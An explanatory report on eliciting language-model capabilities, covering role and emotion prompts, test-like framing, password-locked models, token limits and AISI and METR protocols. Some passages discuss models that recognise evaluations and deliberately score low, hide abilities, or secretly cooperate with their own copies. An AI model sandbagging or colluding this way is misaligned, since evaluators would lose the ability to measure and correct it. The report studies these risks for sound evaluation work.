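The account is about base models, and its authors were unsure how well it would hold after post-training. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* describes base models as prone to drift between voices and the assistants built from them as much steadier. Post-training may make one knowledgeable, helpful character so likely that a sentence in the prompt has little effect.

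### Do expert roles raise scores?

*Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (2023) reported that giving a model a role worked better than asking a plain question or asking for step-by-step reasoning on most of 12 benchmarks. The paper suggests that the role prompted the models to reason in steps. If so, the gain had little to do with expertise, and it should mostly disappear in models that write out steps anyway.

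In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested 162 roles on four families of models, using 2,410 factual questions. Adding a role did not improve accuracy on these questions, where written steps also helped models of that time much less.

In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested whether expert roles helped nine open models on 27 tasks, from law and history to geometry. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, roles either helped or made no statistically clear difference on 78–100% of the tasks. Llama-3.1-70B did best, improving on 37% of the tasks and getting worse on none when the role was fitted to each question, such as "expert in ancient history". But when Gemma-2-27b was given very narrow specialist roles, it got worse on 22% of the tasks and improved on 11%.

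They also tried details that should make no difference, such as "Your name is Gustavo" or a favourite colour. These had a significant effect on 14–59% of the tasks, usually for the worse, and the largest drop was almost 30 points. But the measure takes the worst of twelve names or six colours. If names had no effect, and each had an independent 2.5% chance of looking significantly harmful, at least one of the twelve would look harmful about 26% of the time. Picking the worst result can't be the whole explanation, though, because irrelevant details also lowered scores on average.

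In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) make the largest recent claim for expert roles. They tested 20 models on seven benchmarks and report gains of up to 44 percentage points. They show only the best-scoring role and wording for each model and benchmark, which beat both ordinary prompts about two thirds of the time. But most of the open models were tested with six role prompts (two roles, each in three positions in the prompt). If those six and the two ordinary prompts were all equally good, one of the six would still score best three quarters of the time.

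The 44-point gain probably arose because the scoring program misread many replies. Google's Gemma 3 12B rose from 23% to 67% on AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra questions with five options each. Random guessing would get 20%, and a model that solved 86% of the GSM8K arithmetic problems with a plain prompt would be unlikely to score only slightly higher than that.

Some deliberately unsuitable roles had effects that point the same way:

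| AQuA-RAT score | Best expert role | Politician | Comedian | Poet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7% | 79.5% | 76.8% | 20.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.0% | 78.7% | 68.9% | 37.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55.5% | 31.5% | 40.6% | 3.9% |

Both OpenAI models did slightly better at algebra as politicians than as experts, although Khan and colleagues conclude that a role has to suit the task. Gemma scored 3.9% as a poet, far below chance, so the program probably found no answer in many of its replies. When a reply had no phrase such as "The answer is", the program looked for a capital letter from A to E, so it could count a line of verse beginning with "A" as an answer. The role of poet may have changed the form of the replies much more than the algebra in them.

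### Playing someone who knows less

Khan and colleagues also replaced "expert" in their prompts with "amateur", and scores fell in all 18 combinations of model and benchmark. This comparison is biased because they had chosen the "expert" prompts for their high scores, so almost any change was likely to look harmful. Even "top", which means much the same as "expert", lowered the score in 16 of the 18. Comparing "amateur" with "top" is fairer, since neither was chosen for its scores. "Amateur" did worse than "top" in all 18, by about 2% on average.

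*Principled Personas* found similar results for education. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave models personas with six levels of education, from "uneducated" to graduate, and accuracy rose by an average of 0.7 points per level. The total difference of about 3.5 points is far smaller than the gap between real people with such different schooling. Accuracy often rose with the persona's education in the largest Llama and Gemma models, while the Qwen models mostly showed no clear pattern.

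Models can be bad at playing someone less able. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, used a reading test that 2,359 Norwegian pupils had taken. They told six models to answer as a typical 10-to-11-year-old and added that the pupil might not always be right. The pupils in their comparison group averaged 68.7%, while the models scored between 95.6% and 98.5%, so the role can have lowered any model's score by at most 4.4 percentage points.

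Balog and Bakken got closer to the pupils' results by having the model extract a small number of statements from the text and then answer from those alone. Unlike assigning a role, this removes information that the answers depend on.

In some older models, however, a role clearly lowered scores. In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play children aged one to six in 1,296 conversations. In one task, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, and his mother moves it to a drawer. The simulated child then has to say where Maxi will look. Most real children can answer "the cupboard" from about the age of four, but younger ones often say "the drawer" because they don't take into account that Maxi didn't see the move. The models' answers generally improved with the age of the simulated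 child, although GPT-4 was often right even when playing a one-year-old.

A model has the same abilities when it fails this task in the role of a two-year-old as when it passes in the role of a six-year-old. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) points out that "downplay" is shorthand for the model's capacity to simulate characters of differing ability. Psychologists have written a great deal about how small children fail such tasks, so models may be able to imitate these errors better than a ten-year-old's reading mistakes.

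Correct answers given in character can also mislead. In one conversation, the simulated two-year-old said "Cupboard!", which counts as correct. But the model had added a note that a two-year-old would not understand what Maxi believed, and would therefore expect him to look where the chocolate was last left, which was the drawer. The model seems to have been trying to give a typical wrong answer and to have given the correct one by mistake.

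A model playing a character may also deny knowing something that still affects its answers. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, paired obscure real products and organisations with similar-looking invented names, such as the supplement psyllium husk with "Psyllyer humb". They told models to play people who had never heard of the item. Across 96 questions each, two models never claimed in character to know a real item. But when five models rated the items from 1 to 7, they gave real items with favourable facts on record 0.32 points more than their invented counterparts (95% interval 0.24 to 0.41).

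Someone who really had never heard of psyllium husk might also prefer it to "Psyllyer humb", since "husk" sounds like food. The sound of a name would not easily explain why household chemicals with documented hazards scored 0.57 points lower than their twins. However, real brands with unfavourable facts on record scored 0.63 points higher than theirs, so sounding real may itself raise the score. Human ratings would help to separate the two effects, but Lee and colleagues had none to compare. Still, a tester should not treat a character's "I've never heard of it" as evidence that the model has no information about the item.

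### Emotions and stakes

Another early claim, made in *Large Language Models Understand and Can be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023), was that emotional appeals improve a model's work. Unlike a role, an emotional appeal describes the user, and it might work because people respond differently to someone who is worried or angry.

*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that putting an emotional sentence before a question, such as "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!", usually changed accuracy very little. The study tested six emotions on three open models and six benchmarks. On GSM8K, for example, DeepSeek-V3.2 got 94.97% right without emotion and between 94.6% and 95.4% with it. Stronger wording, up to "I am extremely angry", made little further difference on medical questions, and sentences written by people gave much the same results as those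 written by GPT-4o.

In a separate test on GSM8K, paraphrasing the questions to convey emotion lowered scores more than adding an emotional sentence did. Paraphrases meant to express surprise lowered the scores of four models by about 7 to 8 points. This is weak evidence about the effect of emotion, because the paraphrases may have made the problems harder to follow or changed their meaning.

The effects varied more on SocialIQA, which asks about people's motives and reactions, but no emotion was consistently best. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a small program to choose an emotion for each question, which gave modest gains more reliably than using one emotion throughout. The program learned from questions with known answers, so its success shows that some of the variation was predictable, but not that the model felt encouraged.

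Some users promise a model a tip or threaten it. The sentences in this experiment did neither, so the result doesn't show whether tips or threats matter. If either did raise a score, a tester should check whether the gain came from the model writing more reasoning before its answer. If so, a higher token limit or a request for more detail might work as well.

### Prompts that look like tests

A prompt can also suggest a setting without describing one. Lettered options and a final "Answer:" are common in exams and benchmarks but rare in conversation. A model trained on both may respond differently to an exam-like prompt than to a conversational one, much as people in experiments change their behavior in response to demand characteristics, the cues that suggest what the experimenter expects.

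Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, studied this with pronouns. They gave six open models sentences about people with some physical feature, such as long hair or a moustache, and measured how probable the models made "he", "she" and "they". They varied whether the prompt contained an instruction, as test questions usually do, and whether it mentioned gender. They measured the effect as

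shift = ½ × (|change in "he"| + |change in "she"| + |change in "they"|)

If "he" falls from 60% to 20%, "they" rises from 20% to 60% and "she" stays at 20%, the shift is 0.4, because 40% of the probability has moved. The average shift was about 0.5 for most of the models. Prompts that looked more like tests of gender bias made "they" more likely and "he" less likely. When Gao and Kreiss made gender more prominent in two published bias tests, some of the measured biases changed direction.

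Mentioning gender had a larger effect than adding an instruction in most models, but it does more than hint that the model is being tested. In one task, it changed the question from asking for the "word" that came to mind to asking for the "gendered pronoun". Adding an instruction is a cleaner change, but its effect varied a lot from one physical feature to another.

Gao and Kreiss don't claim that the models recognised a test. Text about gender bias probably uses "they" more than other text, and a model that has learned this pattern would shift in the same way without representing anything as an evaluation. Other researchers have looked for such a representation by training probes to tell benchmark questions from ordinary requests, but a probe may instead learn to detect the distinctive layout of benchmark questions.

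*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, tested this by partly separating a prompt's purpose from its format and genre. The probes responded overwhelmingly to the structured format typical of benchmarks and failed to generalise to free-form prompts of any style. This weakens the probes as evidence that models recognise evaluations, but it doesn't prove that models can't. A model might recognise a test by its content in a way these probes missed, or use the format itself as a clue.

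A model that recognises a test might behave better during it than in use, or might deliberately score low. Even a probe that reliably detects tests would not show that the model acts on the difference between tests and use. To show that, a tester has to compare the model's behaviour on the same task with and without the signs of a test.

### Why framing moves some answers more than others

There is no correct pronoun for an unnamed person with long hair, so the pronoun experiment measured a propensity, or what the models tended to write. Framing seems to have changed this propensity much more than roles and emotions changed accuracy, but the two kinds of result are not directly comparable. The pronoun measure counts every shift in probability, while in an accuracy score, gains on some questions can cancel out losses on others.

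There is still good reason to expect a difference. Suppose a new framing cuts the odds of some answer to a third. An answer with a probability of 50% falls to 25%, but one at 99% falls only to 97%. A choice between pronouns, or between agreeing and disagreeing with a user, is often close, so a small shift in the odds can change the answer. Any current model will almost certainly name Paris as the capital of France, but the choice is also close for facts that a model only half knows. An assigned role could change many individual answers about those facts even if the total score stayed the same.

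## How can a test be designed so that its result supports a claim about capability?

When a new prompt raises a model's score from 40% to 70%, the tester still doesn't know how much the prompt has missed. The model may have shown everything it can do, or a better method might have raised its score to 95%. Testers can judge an elicitation method by trying it on a model known to have a hidden ability.

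### Testing the methods first

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built models for this purpose. Each does well at a task when the prompt contains a password and badly when it doesn't. The researchers then tried to restore the good performance without the password. With such a model, a tester can calculate how much a method brings out:

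share recovered = (score after elicitation − score before) / (score with the password − score before)

Suppose a model solves 10% of a set of programming problems without the password and 50% with it (these figures are invented). If it solves 45% without the password after elicitation, the method has recovered 35 of the 40 percentage points that were hidden, or about 88%.

Fine-tuning on good solutions worked best. In programming and competition mathematics, a single solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 solutions did little better than four. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a whole program. On all three tasks, the final scores were close to the scores with the password.

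Training on poor solutions was less effective. When the examples came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that made many mistakes, the trained models outperformed it but often scored far below what they achieved with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by training it on examples from an earlier Claude, which makes the results less reassuring.

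Reinforcement learning, which needs no solutions to copy, recovered most of the programming performance but did worse on mathematics, because the model's answers without the password were rarely good enough to reward. GRPO stalls for the same reason when every attempt at a problem fails.

Experiments like these can help estimate how often a capable model would fail a test anyway, which a tester has to know before drawing conclusions from a failure. But the estimate applies to a new model only if that model's ability is no harder to elicit, and it may well be harder. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to excel at the hidden task, which may have made the ability easier to elicit. They also didn't make the models resistant to clever prompting, so the study can't show which prompts work best, and many outside testers can use only prompts.

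### Keeping the test questions out of sight

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, summarizes the method used by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Researchers first choose a baseline, the score that any new method has to beat. They decide what kind of analysis they will do and run a small pilot study. Then they work through known techniques, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning, giving the model tools like a command line, generating several replies and picking the best, or having copies of the model criticize each other. They fix glaring failures and check that the model uses its tools properly. Finally, they report the results in a shared format, including the methods that didn't help, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

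Under the protocol, researchers should also avoid data leakage, in which information about the test questions influences the choice of method. They can easily cause it by accident when they try many prompts on the same questions. Suppose 20 prompts would each score 50% in the long run. If their results are independent, the best of them will score about 63% on a 50-question test by luck alone.

International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains how to prevent this and refers to AISI's protocol for more detail. The tester divides the questions into three sets with no overlap:

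- an exploratory set of two to five questions, for trying things out by hand;
- a tuning set, usually 70–80% of the questions, for comparing prompts and settings;
- an evaluation set, usually 20–30%, which the tester doesn't look at until the tuning is finished.

Only the score on the evaluation set counts. With 200 questions, a tester might explore with 4, tune on 147 and keep 49 for evaluation. Keeping these questions separate removes the bias from tuning but makes the result less precise, since a score of 50% on 49 questions has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The guidance calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and a tester with thousands of questions can tune on a much smaller share.

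It also recommends using the same scoring rules for every model, but not always the same prompt. A prompt that suits a model badly gives a poor measure of what that model could do. To compare models at their best, evaluators should tune a prompt for each one, and it seems fair to spend about the same effort on each. An early check is to compare results on the exploratory set with the developer's published scores. A large gap may mean that the hosting company is running a degraded version of the model.

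### How much the model may spend

An agent is a model that works on a task in many steps, using tools and reading the results. Testers usually limit how many tokens it may process, and an agent that reaches the limit fails even if it was making progress. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on two software benchmarks, TerminalBench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro, and by about 22% on mathematics and academic questions.

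The institute's technical paper gives a more modest picture. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much six models from OpenAI and Anthropic gained beyond the limits that published tests already use:

| | Usual limit, in tokens | Raised to | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
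| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two accounts are compatible, because many published software tests already allow far more than 1 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

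Some of the gain also came from extra guesses. The models could submit up to 999 answers in one run, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. In half of the runs, the model learned whether each answer was correct after submitting it. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without. Someone who doesn't know the answer to a question can't provide this feedback, but a hacker can see whether a break-in worked, so the higher figure may be more relevant to attacks.

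Raising the token limit had a large effect on AISI's own hacking tasks. About 8% of the narrower tasks went unsolved until the limit reached at least 10 million tokens. In a longer exercise called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million. AISI also estimates a model's time horizon, which here means how long a task would take a person if the model succeeds at it 80% of the time. For the strongest models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this horizon from about 2 hours to about 14.

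Longer tasks need more tokens, so a token limit cuts off the longest ones first. AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. Newer models also gained more from a higher limit, so a low limit can make progress look slower than it is. For models from the past year, the estimated growth rate of time horizons was about 60% higher with a limit of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

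AISI therefore wants testers to report a curve of scores at different limits. If the curve is still rising at the end, the last score is only a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues measure the remaining growth as

growth at the limit = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀(2)

Growth is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and a curve counts as flat if its growth is below 1. This rule is very sensitive. Many of the curves rest on 500 runs, so each success is worth 0.2 points. One extra success over the last doubling of tokens gives a growth of about 0.7, which counts as flat, and two give about 1.3, which counts as rising.

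Their rule for deciding that a model can do a task is more reliable, because it requires success in at least two of five independent runs. If a model has a 1% chance of succeeding by luck on each run, it will succeed at least once in five runs about 5% of the time, but at least twice only about 0.1% of the time.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, also describes measures based on cost in a note on ways to measure ability. One divides the price of an attempt by its chance of success. If each attempt at a break-in costs $2 and works 8% of the time, a success costs $25 on average. For an attacker who can keep trying, that average cost may matter more than the success rate.

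### Failures that should count and failures that shouldn't

Even with a generous limit, a tester has to decide how to interpret each remaining failure, and METR's elicitation guidelines (2024) give a procedure for this. They class a failure as spurious if it has little to do with ability and is easy to fix, for example when a bug cuts off the instructions or the model gives a refusal that a little fine-tuning would remove. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, as when a model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. Other failures involve trade-offs, where a habit helps on some tasks and hurts on others. For example, an agent that checks every step may make fewer mistakes but run out of tokens.

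The tester first fixes the main causes of failure on a set of practice tasks, then runs the final test. If a spurious failure turns up in the final test, the tester either fixes its cause and reruns the task or counts the task as a success. Real failures count as failures, provided the tester has tried to overcome the main ones on the practice tasks.

Several signs suggest that a score is wrong. If the model fails easy tasks, the elicitation may have been poor. If it occasionally succeeds on a very hard task, it may have made a lucky guess. If its scores vary widely on repeated runs of the same task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, the instructions may be ambiguous or the program running the agent may sometimes crash. If it does much better on the practice tasks than on the final ones, the tester may have tuned the method too closely to the practice tasks.

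Counting a refusal as a success makes sense for a claim about danger, since an attacker might remove the refusals, but it would be misleading in a claim about what ordinary users get. The procedure also relies on judgment. METR calls its recommendations informed guesses because it had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way.

At the end, the testers state that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. METR suggests checking this by having another team try. It has similarly checked its own scaffolds, the programs that pass a model's commands to its tools and return the results. When METR (2026) measured the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, it found that neither Claude Code nor Codex, the specialized scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, beat its default scaffolds. Critics had suspected that they would do much better.

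### What published papers leave out

Readers can judge a test only if they know how it was run, and most academic papers don't tell them enough. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used automated classifiers to audit 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. Among full-text articles about reasoning models, only 21.2% stated whether reasoning was switched on. Gemini 4 Carbon's scores at high and low reasoning effort differed by more than 40 points on some tasks, so a score can be nearly impossible to interpret if the paper omits this setting.

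The papers also tended to test weaker models than the best available. The median gap was 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale on which GPT-5 scores 150 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. Only 18.4% of the full-text papers gave the date of their tests, so the auditors had to estimate the others. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model the index covers, the median gap was 3.5 points. Papers that report dates may be more careful in other ways too, but the 10.45-point figure could still be too high.

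About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A doctor who reads that AI fails at diagnosis may not realize that the researchers tested one small model with its reasoning switched off. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, so they can't say how many conclusions would change with a better model or better elicitation. They propose a 13-item checklist for authors that would at least show readers what the researchers tried.

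### When does failure mean "cannot"?

A success shows that a model can do a task under the conditions of the test. To say that it cannot do the task, a tester has to rule out every reasonable prompt and setting, and nobody can try every reasonable prompt. Greenblatt and colleagues count a prompt as reasonable if it doesn't supply the ability being tested. A prompt that included a French–English dictionary, for example, would not be reasonable in a translation test.

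Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues that a test can support a more limited claim, that certain people won't get a model to do something. If 100 full-time contractors fail, a lone terrorist, who has less time and probably less skill, is unlikely to succeed. The contractors don't have to be better than all the world's researchers, because when someone publishes a new method that the terrorist could use, the contractors can use it too, and the developer can run the test again. This works only if the model stays on the developer's servers, because a developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

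It is harder to rule out that a model will do something in use that it didn't do in the test. Fine-tuning should expose such an ability if three things are true. The model has to hold back on the training tasks as well as the test tasks, the training has to reward it for doing better, and the training has to work. Redwood Research describes ways in which each can fail:

- A developer might have ten dangerous tasks and use five for training. If the model holds back only on secretly cooperating with other copies of itself, and that task is in the test set, the training won't affect it.
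- Human examples may not show the model's best strategy. On one set of research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as people did, so a model trained to imitate people might do worse.
- The training may need more examples than the developer can afford, or the model may never try the strategy that would earn a reward.

Testing the method on models with known hidden abilities reduces these doubts but can't remove them. Researchers can hide only abilities they already know how to bring out, so a method may pass every such test and still miss an ability nobody has seen.

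A later method can overturn a finding that a model cannot do a task, even though the model's weights stay the same, because the earlier testers tried only the methods they knew. In early 2022, a tester who had not thought to ask for step-by-step reasoning might have reported in good faith that text-davinci-002 could not solve most MultiArith problems. More recently, a tester who stopped at 20 million tokens would have reported that no model could complete The Last Ones. METR accepts that this can happen, and says that a team that tried 100 strategies might find one that produced a large improvement within a week.

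A defensible claim therefore includes both the effort and the result. An example is "In December 2026, ten specialists with a month, every published method and 50 million tokens per attempt could not get this model to complete the task." A developer can also leave a safety margin for methods that don't exist yet. The margin may need to be large, because AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as increasing training compute five to twenty times would have.

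### Matching the test to the claim

The same model can have a low score in ordinary use, a high one after weeks of tuning, and stored facts that neither test brings out. These are answers to different questions, and each needs its own test:

| Claim | Test | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Users usually get a right answer | Ordinary questions, default settings, one reply at a time | Several wordings, repeated replies, a guessing baseline |
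| Someone who tries hard can get a right answer | Tuned prompts, tools, perhaps fine-tuning, and a rising token limit | Unseen questions, and equal tries for the plain prompt |
| The model has stored the answer | Cues, such as a first letter or the original passage | A matched retry, wrong cues, and facts the model can't know |

For a claim about average use, the wordings should resemble what users write, typos included, and the tester should count wrong answers separately from admissions of ignorance. If some questions are much more sensitive to wording than others, an average will hide it, so the tester should also report how many questions the model gets right in every wording. Users seldom offer four options to choose from, so open questions are usually better. If the test has to be multiple choice, the tester can correct for guessing:

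share known = (score − g) / (1 − g)

Here g is the score expected from guessing. With four options, g is 25%, and a score of 55% suggests that the model knew about 40% of the answers. The formula assumes that the model either knew an answer or guessed blindly. A model that can rule out one or two options will guess better than chance, so the formula will overestimate how many answers it knew.

A test of the best results a model can be made to give should allow the plain prompt as many tries as the new method. Suppose a method generates ten replies per problem and solves 55% of the problems at least once, while the plain prompt solves each problem 8% of the time. With ten independent tries, the plain prompt would solve about 57% of them at least once, so the method has added nothing. The tester should also say who picks the right reply out of ten, because a user without an answer key may not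 be able to. If the method includes fine-tuning, a measure such as excess description length can help show whether the model already had the ability or learned it in training.

A claim about stored knowledge needs a guessing baseline of a different sort, because a cue can help a model that has never met the fact. The tester could give the same cue for facts from before and after the end of the model's training. Suppose the questions are about who won various sports matches, and the cue is the first letter of the winner's name. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

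| | Matches before training ended | Matches after training ended |
|---|---|---|
| Matched retry, no cue | 43% | 5% |
| First letter given | 64% | 20% |

The model can only guess the later results, so the second column gives g. By the formula, the model had stored and could produce 40% of the earlier results without the letter and 55% with it. The letter therefore adds 15 percentage points, whereas a tester who ignored guessing would credit it with 21. This correction requires the two sets of matches to be equally easy to guess. If the earlier matches more often involve famous teams that usually win, some of the 15 points will still come from guessing.
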